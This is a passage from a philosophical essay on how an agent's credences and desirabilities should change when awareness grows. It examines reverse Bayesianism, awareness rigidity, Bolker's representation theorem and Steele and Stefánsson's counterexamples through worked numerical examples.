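The ratios follow in two steps. By the definition of conditional probability, P+(A and T*)/P+(T*) = P(A), and likewise for another old proposition B. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P+(T*), so

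P+(A and T*)/P+(B and T*) = P(A)/P(B), provided P(B) is above 0.

If A and B can be true only within the old domain, "A and T*" is the same proposition as A, and the equation becomes P+(A)/P+(B) = P(A)/P(B). Karni and Vierø's theorem preserves this ratio for states.

The proviso matters because an old proposition can also be true in new ways. Suppose our cinema-goer had credence 2/3 that the film was German and 1/3 that it was French. She then thinks of dramas, gives them 0.4, and expects any drama to be French. Given T*, her credences in German and French are still 2/3 and 1/3, as awareness rigidity requires. But her unconditional credences are now 0.6·2/3 = 0.4 in German and 0.6·1/3 + 0.4 = 0.6 in French.

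She has therefore broken reverse Bayesianism as Steele and Stefánsson define it, because they require a constant ratio between the credences in any two incompatible basic propositions, and "French" and "German" are basic. They exclude propositions containing "not" because the credences in "thriller" and "not a thriller" always add up to 1. If their ratio had to stay constant, the credence in "thriller" could never fall to make room for dramas. Awareness rigidity doesn't need this exclusion. It also seems to state Bradley's idea better, because her old opinion that German films were more likely was about thrillers and comedies, and it gives her no reason to expect dramas to follow the same pattern.

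Awareness rigidity also covers refinement, where P+(T*) = 1 and the equation reduces to P+(A) = P(A). Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes Bradley's own example of someone thinking about tomorrow's weather. If this person gives "cold and cloudy" a credence of 0.2 and then realises that the day may or may not be humid, that credence should not change, just as the director's old states kept their probabilities when she learned of Gamma.

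One can apply the equation only if one already knows which new proposition counts as the old A. Mahtani's own objection to the rule relies on cases where there are two candidates.

### New scientific theories

Philosophers of science face a version of the same problem. Bayesians who assess how well evidence supports a theory need a credence in that theory, but scientists have no credence in a theory that nobody has invented. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose supplementing conditionalisation with a rule for introducing new hypotheses. The rule preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses.

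In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the legally required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The chance of this is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, without the precautions and 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, with them. If she thought the two hypotheses equally likely at the start, she should now think the kitchen 3.2 million times more likely to have skipped the precautions than to have taken them. Instead, the result leads her to wonder whether the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever the kitchen did.

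She hasn't ordered another dish, so the support for the new hypothesis must come from the five positive results. But she has already conditionalised on them, and doing so again changes nothing. This is the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Wenmackers and Romeijn argue that we have to deal with the arrival of the hypothesis before we can say how the old evidence supports it. Suppose the inspector decides that she should have given contamination a credence of 1 per cent before the meal and divided the rest equally between the original hypotheses. The five results then raise her credence in contamination to about 98 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent is still split between careless and careful kitchens in the ratio of 3.2 million to one.

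Unlike Bradley, Wenmackers and Romeijn assume that the agent always has a catch-all hypothesis, and each new hypothesis takes its probability from it. John Earman had objected that, under such a scheme, each new theory would have to take its probability from an ever smaller remainder. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid giving the catch-all a specific probability by representing it with sets of probability assignments. Since their hypotheses always exclude each other, no old hypothesis can gain probability from a new one, as "French" did from dramas.

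An agent who conserves ratios among her old hypotheses can still be misled by bad new ones. Under ordinary Bayesian conditions, an agent who gives the true hypothesis some credence can be confident that her predictions will eventually match those of that hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's agent loses this guarantee, because she may face an endless stream of false hypotheses, each tailored to the data so far. The old evidence gives each one a high credence when it arrives, at the expense of the true hypothesis, and by the time new data refute it, another has arrived. The paper proposes restricting how much a new hypothesis may benefit from old evidence. The same issue arises on a smaller scale with the punter's 0.1 for the third horse, because Bradley's three principles put no limit on that credence.

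### Conditional desirability

Jeffrey's desirabilities cannot simply stay as they are when awareness grows, because the tautology has desirability 0 and the tautology changes. Bradley's treatment of supposition suggests what could stay fixed instead. He defines the desirability of B given A as

V(B given A) = V(A and B) − V(A).

Conditional desirability is defined like conditional probability, but with subtraction in place of division. Supposing that it will rain tomorrow means treating rain as settled and judging everything else on that basis. If rain has desirability −3 and getting wet in the rain has −5, the desirability of getting wet given rain is −2. This is the difference that getting wet makes when it rains, and it doesn't depend on how bad the rain itself is. The tautology has probability 1 and desirability 0 under any supposition, as it does without one.

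Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, had already used conditional attitudes of this sort to model how preferences change. When a change in someone's beliefs changes her preferences, he takes her conditional preferences to stay the same. In the chapter of 2017, in a passage that Mahtani quotes, he asks an agent who becomes aware of new, incompatible prospects to "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". Combining that demand with his definition of conditional desirability gives a rule of the same form as awareness rigidity:

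V+(A given T*) = V(A) for every old proposition A with credence above 0.

This equation is reconstructed from Bradley's definitions, not quoted from him. Written out, it is V+(A and T*) − V+(T*) = V(A). Subtracting the equation for an old proposition B from the one for A cancels V+(T*), so V+(A and T*) − V+(B and T*) = V(A) − V(B). The extension thus preserves the ratios of old credences and the differences between old desirabilities. If an agent obeys both equations, her new attitudes can be called a conservative extension of her old ones.

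### Thinking of dramas

The cinema-goer began with a credence of 0.5 each in thriller and comedy. She valued a thriller at 6 and a comedy at 2, so the visit was worth 4. She now thinks of dramas, gives them a credence of 0.2, and values a drama at 9. Awareness rigidity requires her credences in thriller and comedy to stay equal, so each becomes 0.4. The visit is now worth 0.4·6 + 0.4·2 + 0.2·9 = 5, and subtracting 5 from each value gives the new desirabilities.

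| Proposition | Credence before | Desirability before | Credence after | Desirability after | Desirability after, given T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.5 | +2 | 0.4 | +1 | +2 |
| Comedy | 0.5 | −2 | 0.4 | −3 | −2 |
| Drama | none | none | 0.2 | +4 | none |
| Thriller or comedy (T*) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1 | 0 |

The desirabilities of thriller and comedy have both dropped by 1, so the gap between them is still 4. The old domain, "thriller or comedy", now has desirability −1, because she would be sorry to hear that the film isn't a drama. Subtracting −1 from +1 and −3 gives the original values, +2 and −2, as the rule requires.

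The drop of 1 is 0.2·(9 − 4), so it depends only on how likely a drama is and how much better it would be than her old average evening. If she hated dramas and assigned them −1, the visit would be worth 3, and thriller and comedy would rise to +3 and −1. Learning that the film is a comedy would be less bad than before because it would rule out a drama, which would be worse.

Her desirabilities for "thriller" and "comedy" were also +1 and −3 in the first section, where she hadn't thought of dramas and her credence in a thriller had risen to 0.75. An observer who knew only these two desirabilities could not tell whether she had become more confident of a thriller or had thought of dramas. The desirability of "thriller or comedy" would settle it, since it stays at 0 in the first case and falls to −1 in the second. The rise in confidence does not extend her old attitudes conservatively, because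 she no longer values a thriller at +2 given the old domain.

The desirability rule and awareness rigidity are not independent. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, if A and B are incompatible and differ in desirability, then

P(A given A or B) = (V(A or B) − V(B))/(V(A) − V(B)).

The right-hand side contains only differences between desirabilities, which the desirability rule preserves. So if "thriller", "comedy" and "thriller or comedy" still have desirabilities of +2, −2 and 0 given the old domain, the conditional credence in a thriller has to be (0 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.5. Two equally desirable possibilities also keep the ratio of their credences, because each keeps its ratio to a third possibility with a different desirability. Hence, unless the agent is indifferent between all the old possibilities, the desirability rule entails awareness rigidity, so any good counterexample to awareness rigidity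 is also a counterexample to the desirability rule. Awareness rigidity doesn't entail the desirability rule, because she could keep her credences in the ratio of one to one and still decide, on thinking of dramas, that thrillers are rather childish.

Like the director who switched from Alpha to Beta, she can extend her attitudes conservatively and still change what she does. If an evening at home is worth 4.5 to her, she will now go to the cinema instead, because of her credence in drama and the value she gives it, which the two equations do not determine. She may not have definite numbers for these. In an earlier paper, *Revising incomplete attitudes*, Bradley represents people without settled opinions by sets of probability and desirability functions. The two equations could then apply to each permissible pair of functions. If her credence in drama ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 and a drama were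 still worth 9, the visit would be worth anything from 4.5 to 5.5, and she might have no settled preference between going out and a better evening at home worth 5.

### Splitting thrillers into easy and difficult ones

Suppose that she thinks of language difficulty instead. The possibilities split without any new ones appearing outside them, so T* is the new tautology, V+(T*) = 0, and the rule requires that V+(A) = V(A). A thriller must still have a desirability of +2, or 6 on her original scale. She now judges that 75 per cent of thrillers are in easy language and that an easy thriller is worth 8. By the averaging rule, the value x of a difficult thriller has to satisfy

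0.75·8 + 0.25·x = 6,

so x = 0. Whether or not she has ever sat through a thriller she could barely follow, the rule commits her to finding it worse than any evening she had considered before.

Awareness rigidity constrains her credences less. It requires only that her credences in easy and difficult thrillers add up to her old credence in thrillers. With desirabilities, she has three new judgements to make: how likely a thriller is to be in easy language, how desirable an easy thriller is, and how desirable a difficult one is. Her old desirability of 6 for thrillers lets her make only two of these judgements freely. If she is sure that a difficult thriller has desirability 5 and an easy one 8, she has to lower the share of easy thrillers from 75 per cent to a third. If she is also sure of the 75 per cent, the desirability of a thriller becomes 0.75·8 + 0.25·5 = 7.25 instead of 6, which violates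 the rule.

In another passage that Mahtani quotes, Bradley argues that the old judgement should constrain the new ones because discovering that one's categories were too coarse gives one no reason to change one's attitude to the coarse prospects. This is convincing when the old judgement rests on experience. Suppose she has seen dozens of foreign thrillers at this cinema and the evenings were worth 6 on average. Some of the films were in difficult language, though she never classified them that way, so the 6 already reflects whatever difficulty did to her enjoyment. The 8 and the 75 per cent are guesses she made a moment ago. If they imply that difficult thrillers are worth 0 and she finds that hard to believe, she should suspect the guesses first, because people are often better at judging a familiar whole than at valuing parts they have only just distinguished.

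The objection is that many coarse judgements are not averages over anything. If she arrived at 6 by picturing a thriller she could follow, then 6 was really the value of an easy thriller. If difficult thrillers are worth 2 and make up a quarter of the total, a thriller is worth 0.75·6 + 0.25·2 = 5. On this view, moving to 5 corrects an oversight, and an agent who kept the 6 would be keeping a value that she now knows doesn't account for difficult thrillers.

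The Icelandic choice between coal and hydropower strengthens the objection. Suppose that the decision-makers of 1904 valued a future with imported coal at 6, and that someone then persuaded them to give a credence of 0.9 to coal contributing to global warming and to value coal with warming at only 1. For coal as a whole to stay at 6, coal without warming would have to be worth 51. Bradley can reply that they have acquired evidence as well as awareness, so the case needs two steps. When they first think of warming, they might give it a credence of 0.5 and value warming-free coal at 11, since the average of 1 and 11 is 6. The evidence then raises the credence to 0.9, and the value of coal falls to 0.9·1 + 0.1·11 = 2. It is sensible for the value to fall, but they still have to value warming-free coal at 11, when it was presumably what they had in mind at the start and valued at 6.

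Pettigrew (2022) holds in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that awareness growth constrains credences considerably less than new evidence does. The thriller and coal examples suggest that the same is true of desirabilities under refinement. Whether an agent should keep her old value depends on how she arrived at it, which the functions P and V do not record. She has good reason to keep a value of 6 if she remembers that it summarises many evenings, but she cannot tell whether to keep it if she has only the number.

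### Joyce's objection and the moving tautology

The rule depends on measuring conditional desirability as a difference, which the philosopher James Joyce has argued against. Bradley calls this measure relative because V(B given A) is how much better or worse B makes things once A holds. An absolute measure would give the desirability of A and B holding together. Joyce prefers an absolute measure for desirability but keeps the usual relative one for probability, a combination Bradley finds odd.

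Joyce's argument uses an example in which someone is choosing between birdwatching and surfing. She doesn't know whether her friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit, but the chance of binoculars is 0.6 whichever she chooses. According to Joyce, she has to compare how good it would be for the friend to bring binoculars supposing she goes birdwatching with how good it would be supposing she goes surfing. Relative measures seem ill suited to this comparison.

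| | Value with binoculars | Value with wetsuit | Expected value | Binoculars, relative to the activity | Wetsuit, relative to the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birdwatching | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | +3.2 | −4.8 |
| Surfing | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | −2.4 | +3.6 |

Birdwatching is the better choice, by 6.8 to 5.4. She could not choose from the relative figures alone, because they average out to 0 within each activity, and the largest of them, +3.6, is for surfing.

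Bradley replies that the agent has more than that. The expected values of 6.8 and 5.4 come from the values of four complete situations, such as birdwatching with binoculars, which she judges from her current standpoint. She compares the situation she would bring about by birdwatching with the one she would bring about by surfing, whereas Joyce describes the same calculation as comparing the status quo under two suppositions. Bradley accepts that people can make comparisons across suppositions, since anyone with the numbers can work out V(B given A) and V(D given C) and see which is greater. But he argues that a theory of decision shouldn't start from such comparisons, because people can't make them without at least rough numerical desirabilities. The reply succeeds on the narrow question of whether the relative measure prevents an agent from choosing.

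The choice between absolute and relative desirability matters more when growing awareness changes the tautology. An absolute version of the desirability rule would require that V+(A and T*) = V(A), so the old tautology would have V+(T*) = 0. The new tautology also has desirability 0, which is an average of the desirabilities of T* and the new possibilities, so the new possibilities would have to average 0 too. The cinema-goer could discover dramas only if an evening with one were worth exactly 4, as much as an average evening had been before. No rational agent could ever think of anything better or worse than what she already expected, which is absurd. The relative version avoids this by subtracting V+(T*) from V+(A and T*).

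A defender of the absolute measure could instead give up Jeffrey's zero and keep the original scale, on which thriller and comedy stay at 6 and 2, "thriller or comedy" stays at 4, and the tautology rises from 4 to 5. The absolute rule then works, but it allows exactly the same preferences as the relative rule, unless something outside her preferences fixes what a value of 6 means before and after. The relative rule would also let her lower every old value by 1, so that thriller and comedy fall to 5 and 1, while a drama stays at 9. This gives the same preferences as leaving the old values alone and putting a drama at 10, which the absolute rule allows because neither rule determines what a drama is worth.

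## What an unchanged preference ranking leaves undetermined

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent whose awareness grows can keep her whole ranking of the old possibilities while her probability ratios change, because two agents can rank every proposition in the same order and still disagree about how likely many of them are. Karni and Vierø obtain constant probability ratios from conditions on preferences alone. A similar result for propositions would avoid comparing the agent's old and new credences, which nobody can observe directly, but in Jeffrey's theory it would require more than an unchanged ranking.

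### Bolker's theorem

Ethan Bolker proved in his dissertation when a ranking of propositions fits Jeffrey's theory. Broome's (1990) *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* restates the result for economists. The agent ranks every proposition in an algebra except the contradiction. The algebra must be complete, meaning it contains the disjunction of any set of its propositions, even an infinite one. It must also be atomless, meaning every proposition except the contradiction splits into more specific ones. The cinema-goer's algebra is not atomless, because she has no way to split "French thriller".

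Her ranking must cover every pair of propositions, be transitive, and be continuous in a technical sense. It must also meet two further conditions:

- **Averaging.** If A and B are incompatible and she prefers A to B, she ranks "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- **Impartiality.** Suppose that A and B are incompatible and she is indifferent between them. Suppose also that, for some C incompatible with both and not equally good, she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Then she is indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D incompatible with A and B.

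Impartiality concerns a test for equal credence. The cinema-goer finds a French thriller and a German thriller equally good. If she is also indifferent between "French thriller or French comedy" and "German thriller or French comedy", she must think the two thrillers equally likely, since the likelier one would do more to offset the comedy. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whatever third proposition replaces the comedy. Broome admits that this explanation presupposes expected utility, but thinks the corresponding postulate in Savage's theory is no better off. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, find no justification for impartiality apart from its use in deriving a probability function. Bolker needs it, though, because averaging and continuity alone give a representation too general for decision theory,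 as he explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*.

Under these conditions, there are a probability function P and a desirability function V such that V obeys Jeffrey's averaging rule and she likes A at least as much as B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). But they are not the only such pair. Bolker proved that P′ and V′ represent the same ranking if and only if there are numbers a, b, c and d such that, for every proposition X,

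P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b)/(cV(X) + d)

and the numbers meet three conditions, where T is the tautology:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the order of the desirabilities;
- cV(T) + d = 1, which makes P′(T) equal to 1;
- cV(X) + d > 0 for every X in the ranking, which keeps all the credences positive.

Any such pair represents the same ranking. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, P·V adds up over incompatible propositions, just as P does. P′ and P′·V′ are both sums of multiples of P and P·V, so they add up too. V′ therefore obeys the averaging rule with respect to P′. The order is the same because V′(A) − V′(B) equals V(A) − V(B) multiplied by a positive number. The hard part of Bolker's proof is showing that no other pair represents the ranking.

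If both V and V′ give the tautology desirability 0, then b = 0 and d = 1, so only a and c can vary. Changing a changes only the unit of desirability, while changing c changes both the desirabilities and the credences. In either case P′(X)·V′(X) = a·P(X)·V(X), so the ranking determines the product of credence and desirability up to a unit, but not credence and desirability separately.

### Thrillers and comedies again

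If we double the unit of desirability, the cinema-goer's +2 for a thriller and −2 for a comedy become +1 and −1. Her credence in each is 0.5. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ | P·V = P′·V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.5 | +1 | 0.75 | +2/3 | +0.5 |
| Thriller or French | 0.75 | +1/3 | 0.875 | +2/7 | +0.25 |
| French | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Comedy | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

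P and V give the same preference order as P′ and V′. Under P and V, a thriller and a comedy are equally likely, and a comedy is as far below an average evening as a thriller is above it. Under P′ and V′, a thriller is three times as likely as a comedy, and news of a comedy is three times as bad as news of a thriller is good. Her preferences among the fifteen propositions she ranks therefore cannot determine which description is right.

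If we multiply V′ by 1.5, a thriller has desirability +1 and a comedy −3. She had the same numbers earlier, when her credence in a thriller rose to 0.75 and her tastes stayed the same. So a real change of opinion would have left her ranking of the film propositions unchanged. If her algebra had included an evening at home, that change might have shown up in her ranking, since she would have come to value the visit more relative to staying in. But the larger algebra would also have had alternative representations.

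Some credences are the same in every representation. "French" is exactly as desirable as the tautology, so its credence stays at 0.5, and any two equally desirable propositions keep the ratio of their credences. Ratios between propositions of unequal desirability can change, but the most and least desirable propositions limit how far, because cV(X) + 1 must be above 0 for every proposition X. The film propositions range from −1 to +1, so c can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and her credence in a thriller can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. If she also assigned desirability −100 to a serious accident and +100 to a large inheritance, c would have to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the ratio of her credence in a thriller to her credence in a comedy could not go above 1.01/0.99, or about 1.02.

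How terrible a prospect is also depends on the choice of representation, so the problem is not necessarily negligible for someone who has considered both terrible and wonderful prospects. With c = 0.5, a prospect's desirability changes from −1.99 to −398, and its credence falls to 1/200 of its original value. A prospect at a given place in the ranking can therefore be represented as a fairly likely nuisance or a remote catastrophe. Broome makes the related point that an unbounded desirability function need not imply extreme desirability.

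### Keeping the ranking when awareness grows

Bolker's theorem concerns one ranking at one time. Its application to awareness growth is an inference from the theorem and is not taken from a published source.

Suppose that the cinema-goer thinks of dramas, and that afterwards she ranks "A and T*" above "B and T*" exactly when she used to rank A above B. Her new credences and desirabilities given the old domain T* represent this ranking, and so do her old ones. If the old algebra meets Bolker's conditions, the two pairs can differ only as P′ and V′ differ from P and V. There must therefore be a number c such that

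P+(A given T*) = P(A)(cV(A) + 1) for every old proposition A.

The ratio of her credences in A and B within the old domain is then the old ratio multiplied by (cV(A) + 1)/(cV(B) + 1). Awareness rigidity requires c = 0, but the unchanged ranking allows other values. With c = 0.5 and a credence of 0.2 in dramas, her credence in a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and her credence in a comedy falls to 0.2, although she has learned nothing about thrillers or comedies and her preferences among the old propositions are unchanged. A conservative extension rules out this shift because it preserves the differences between desirabilities as well as their order.

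The leeway is limited because the same c applies to every old proposition. If c is above 0, she becomes more confident of everything better than average and less confident of everything worse, while the bad prospects become worse relative to the good ones. If c is below 0, the reverse happens. She cannot become more confident of one good prospect and less confident of another equally good one. If she keeps the ratio of her credences in even one pair of old propositions that differ in desirability, c must be 0, and she keeps the credence ratios for all the other pairs too.

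Whether this is a problem for ranking-based rules depends on what credences are. If an agent's credences are nothing more than her preferences, there is no fact about which of the permissible pairs was hers. We can then choose the old pair that matches her new attitudes given T*, so that she counts as having kept her ratios, and awareness rigidity requires only that she keep the ranking. If she has credences that her preferences don't settle, she may keep the ranking and still have changed her mind without any reason.

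Bradley's argument about the horse race supports the second view, since he appeals to the punter's reasons for thinking one horse more likely to win than the other. One contributor to the online discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* describes the non-unique probabilities as a built-in form of imprecision. That is fair, but this imprecision differs from that of an undecided punter, whose permissible functions may rank propositions differently, whereas all of Bolker's give the same ranking.

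### Why acts settle the ratios

A choice that Jeffrey's agent never faces would show whether the cinema-goer's real attitudes are P and V or P′ and V′. Suppose the cinema offers to toss a fair coin and show a thriller on heads and a comedy on tails. If her real attitudes are P and V, the offer is worth 0.5·1 + 0.5·(−1) = 0, the same as an ordinary visit. If they are P′ and V′, the offer is worth 0.5·(2/3) + 0.5·(−2) = −2/3, and she should refuse it.

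She could add the coin to her algebra, but the closest she could get to having it decide the film is the proposition "heads and a thriller, or tails and a comedy". This describes how the coin and the film turn out, without making the film depend on the coin. On hearing it, someone with credences P′ would still think a thriller three times as likely as a comedy, so the proposition has desirability 0 on both representations. Broome argues that Bolker's result is loose because propositions in Jeffrey's theory keep their own probabilities when the agent combines them. Other theories let the theorist attach any outcome to any state or chance, which may require causal connections that don't exist, such as a coin that decides tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his theory was that the agent does not have to imagine such connections.

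Karni and Vierø's agent has to preserve the relative probabilities of the events she was already aware of. She ranks acts that can yield any lottery in any state, and this ranking fixes her probabilities both before and after the discovery, with no free parameter c. Awareness consistency links the two rankings, so it also links the probabilities.

*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's probabilities are unique only if a constant act has the same utility in every state. The same is true of Karni and Vierø's probabilities. If we halve the probability of one state relative to the rest and double the utility of everything that happens in it, the agent's ranking of acts stays the same. So, strictly, awareness consistency preserves the ratios between states of probability times the size of the utility unit. The ratios of the probabilities themselves stay constant only if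 a discovery doesn't change how those units compare.

### What a unique probability demands of a limited agent

The least intrusive remedy within Jeffrey's theory is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit. The wider the range of desirabilities, the closer c must be to 0, and without limits c must equal 0. Other theories usually exclude unlimited utilities because such utilities allow gambles of infinite value, as in the St Petersburg paradox. In Jeffrey's theory, nobody can construct such a gamble, since that would require attaching chosen probabilities to the outcomes.

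Unlimited desirability is hard to express in terms of preference. A ranking with no best and no worst proposition is not enough, because desirabilities can approach a limit without reaching it. Broome calls Jeffrey's own condition intuitively opaque, and Mongin and Baccelli call the assumption of unlimited desirability artificial. An agent who distinguishes only finitely many possibilities cannot have unlimited desirabilities, because one possibility will be the best and another the worst.

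A natural remedy, from Joyce (1999), is to add the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely, together with a condition that makes them cohere with her preferences. If the cinema-goer judges thrillers and comedies equally likely, P′ cannot be her credence function. If she still makes that judgement about the old domain after thinking of dramas, c must be 0. Judging thrillers more likely than comedies would only narrow the range of c. Mongin and Baccelli object that using Joyce's theorem means giving up decision theory's traditional derivation of belief from preference alone. Joyce accepts this because he denies that the laws of rational belief rest on the laws of rational desire. For the study of awareness growth the loss seems small, since a rule about keeping credences presupposes that the agent has them.

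Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, still starts from preference alone but has the agent rank conditional propositions as well as ordinary ones. An example is "if the coin lands heads, the film is a thriller, and if it lands tails, a comedy". In Bradley's theory, the desirability of this prospect is the average of the two outcomes' desirabilities, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, so her ranking of it distinguishes P from P′, as the cinema's offer did. He proves that her credences are then unique and her desirabilities unique up to a choice of unit.

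The assumptions behind this proof are heavy:

- She has a complete ranking of all these prospects, though Bradley concedes that completeness is not strictly a principle of rationality.
- However many prospects she compares, there is always a coin-like proposition that she thinks as likely as not and that makes no difference to how she values them.
- For any two ordinary propositions, some further condition would make the first exactly as desirable as the second. Bradley admits that this is far from weak, but holds that it only makes the theorem easier to prove.
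- For any two prospects there is a third whose desirability is the sum of theirs. So there is always something twice as desirable as any good prospect, and the unlimited range of desirabilities returns. Bradley notes that one could restrict this assumption to prospects within certain bounds, at the cost of more complicated mathematics.

These remedies matter for Bradley's wider project of recovering Savage's theory within Jeffrey's. Mongin and Baccelli point out that the expected-utility formula in his book is not preserved when P′ and V′ replace P and V. Bradley answers that he relies mainly on Joyce's theorem there and could use his own instead. This addresses the objection about uniqueness, but doesn't explain why the formula should hold for one pair and not the other.

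An agent with a complete atomless algebra can always draw a finer distinction within anything she has considered. Mongin and Baccelli argue that this limits the range of cases to which Bolker's theorem applies. Savage also needs infinitely many states, but other theorists have derived expected utility with finitely many, as Anscombe and Aumann did with the lotteries that Karni and Vierø use. The finite versions of Bolker's theorem that Mongin and Baccelli discuss prove only that P and V exist, not how far they are unique. A finite ranking without ties is a finite list of strict inequalities, and small enough changes to P and V preserve them all. An agent with such a ranking can therefore change her ratios in more ways than by varying the single number c. The cinema-goer can vary only c, because the ties in her ranking force her to think the two thrillers equally likely, and likewise the two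 comedies.

The averaging condition also prevents B from having probability 0 whenever she prefers A to B, because "A or B" would then be exactly as desirable as A. Bolker replies that she can leave propositions with probability 0 out of the algebra. But the algebra would then omit both the possibilities she has ruled out and those she has never thought of, without distinguishing them. The doctors in Panama would look just like people who had never heard of yellow fever. Karni and Vierø use null states to distinguish these cases.

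Bradley agrees that the atomlessness of Bolker's algebra seems to be in tension with a theory of rationality for bounded agents, especially when combined with complete preferences, and gives this as part of his reason for developing a theory that allows incomplete ones. Incomplete preferences are more realistic, but they determine an agent's credences even less tightly. Awareness rigidity doesn't need Bolker's algebra, and it applies to four possibilities as easily as to infinitely many. But it does need the agent to have credences in the old propositions that don't have to be worked out from her preferences.

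## Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples

An agent with definite credences in the old propositions can have good reason to change the ratios between those credences when her awareness grows. Steele and Stefánsson give three examples of this and conclude that neither reverse Bayesianism nor awareness rigidity is a general requirement of rationality, one that holds for any credences and any growth in awareness. They allow that constant ratios may be defensible in the settings that defenders of reverse Bayesianism had in mind, where the new possibilities exclude the old ones, such as Karni and Vierø's new states or Wenmackers and Romeijn's rival theories.

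### The rule in general form

To answer this, they need a version that doesn't depend on a particular model of decisions. It covers any two incompatible basic propositions A and B, such as "thriller" and "comedy", whose credences are above 0:

P+(A)/P+(B) = P(A)/P(B).

Steele and Stefánsson use the example of a tenant to explain why Reverse Bayesianism is restricted to incompatible propositions. She wonders whether her rent will rise and whether her new neighbours will be noisy, and then realises that the landlord might sell the flat. Her credences about the rent must shrink to make room for a sale, but her credences about the neighbours need not. If they stay the same, the ratio of her credence in "noisy neighbours" to her credence in "higher rent" changes, though she has made no mistake. Similarly, the restriction to basic propositions allows our cinema-goer, if she gives dramas a credence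 of 0.2, to lower her credence in "thriller" from 0.5 to 0.4 while keeping her credence in "French" at 0.5.

Which propositions are basic depends on the agent's vocabulary. Someone with a single word for "French or German" would have different basic propositions and so different ratios to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson accept this, because on their account the basic propositions define what an agent is aware of.

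### Relativity, a surprise party and a cinema owner

The recipe for a counterexample is to find a new proposition that the agent regards as evidence for one old proposition over another.

Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, on which all observers measure the same speed of light however fast they are moving. But they could have had opinions about whether the measured speed would depend on the observer's motion. When they learned of Einstein's theory and came to accept it, they became more confident that the speed was constant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist who knows only Newton's theory has credence 0.9 that the speed varies and 0.1 that it is constant. He then learns of relativity, gives it credence 0.5, and keeps the nine-to-one split within Newton's theory. His credence that the speed varies falls to 0.45, and his credence that it is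 constant rises to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. The ratio of his credences in these two incompatible basic propositions has changed from 9:1 to 9:11.

In the second example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would work late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends or acquaintances. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, and his confidence in an affair falls relative to his confidence in a warm friendship. Unlike the physicists, who had never heard of relativity, he had heard of surprise parties before, but he still counts as unaware in Steele and Stefánsson's broad sense.

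In the third counterexample, the cinema-goer becomes aware that the film's language may be easy or difficult. She knows the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. Suppose she gives easy language a probability of 0.8, and gives a thriller a probability of 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult.

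| | Thriller | Comedy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy language | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Difficult language | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

Her credences in a thriller and a comedy were 50:50 and are now 62:38. Her desirabilities change too. If an easy thriller is worth 8 to her and a difficult one 0, the value of a thriller rises from 6 to about 7.2, because easy ones now make up 0.56/0.62, or about 90 per cent, of her credence in thrillers. If a comedy is still worth 2 whatever its language, the gap between the genres grows from 4 to 5.2, and the value of the visit rises from 4 to 5.24. She would now choose the visit over an evening at home worth 4.5.

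### New possibilities for old ones

Steele and Stefánsson explain the examples with their model of awareness. Philosophers often treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and awareness growth as a finer division of a fixed set of worlds. Steele and Stefánsson want to represent the agent's own perspective, so they build her possibilities from the basic propositions she is currently aware of. Each possibility is a truth function that assigns true or false to every one of these propositions.

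Before the cinema-goer thinks of language difficulty, she has four basic propositions, and "thriller" corresponds to two functions on them. Afterwards she has six, and "thriller" corresponds to four functions on them. Strictly speaking, none of her old possibilities is among the new ones, because a function on four propositions is not a function on six. The proposition "thriller" has not changed, but it corresponds to a different set of possibilities and may relate differently to other propositions.

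When an agent learns that a film is a thriller, we can distinguish the credences that this evidence affects directly from those it leaves unchanged, which are her credences conditional on "thriller". Steele and Stefánsson argue that we cannot make this distinction when her awareness grows, because any proposition may become relevant to any other in a new way. They conclude that she need not hold any aspect of her credences fixed.

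The model alone doesn't establish this. The possibilities are just as new for someone who realises that tomorrow may be humid, and nobody thinks that this should change how likely she finds rain relative to sunshine. Steele and Stefánsson hesitate to read too much into the formal representation and offer it only as some explanation of why a violation may be reasonable, so the examples have to show that violations occur. The model is also contested. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* rejects the usual argument that orthodox Bayesians would need defective catch-alls to accommodate awareness growth.

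### Awareness rigidity for refinement and expansion

The physicist still thinks that, given Newton's theory, a varying speed is nine times as likely as a constant one. This suggests replacing reverse Bayesianism with awareness rigidity, P+(A given T*) = P(A).

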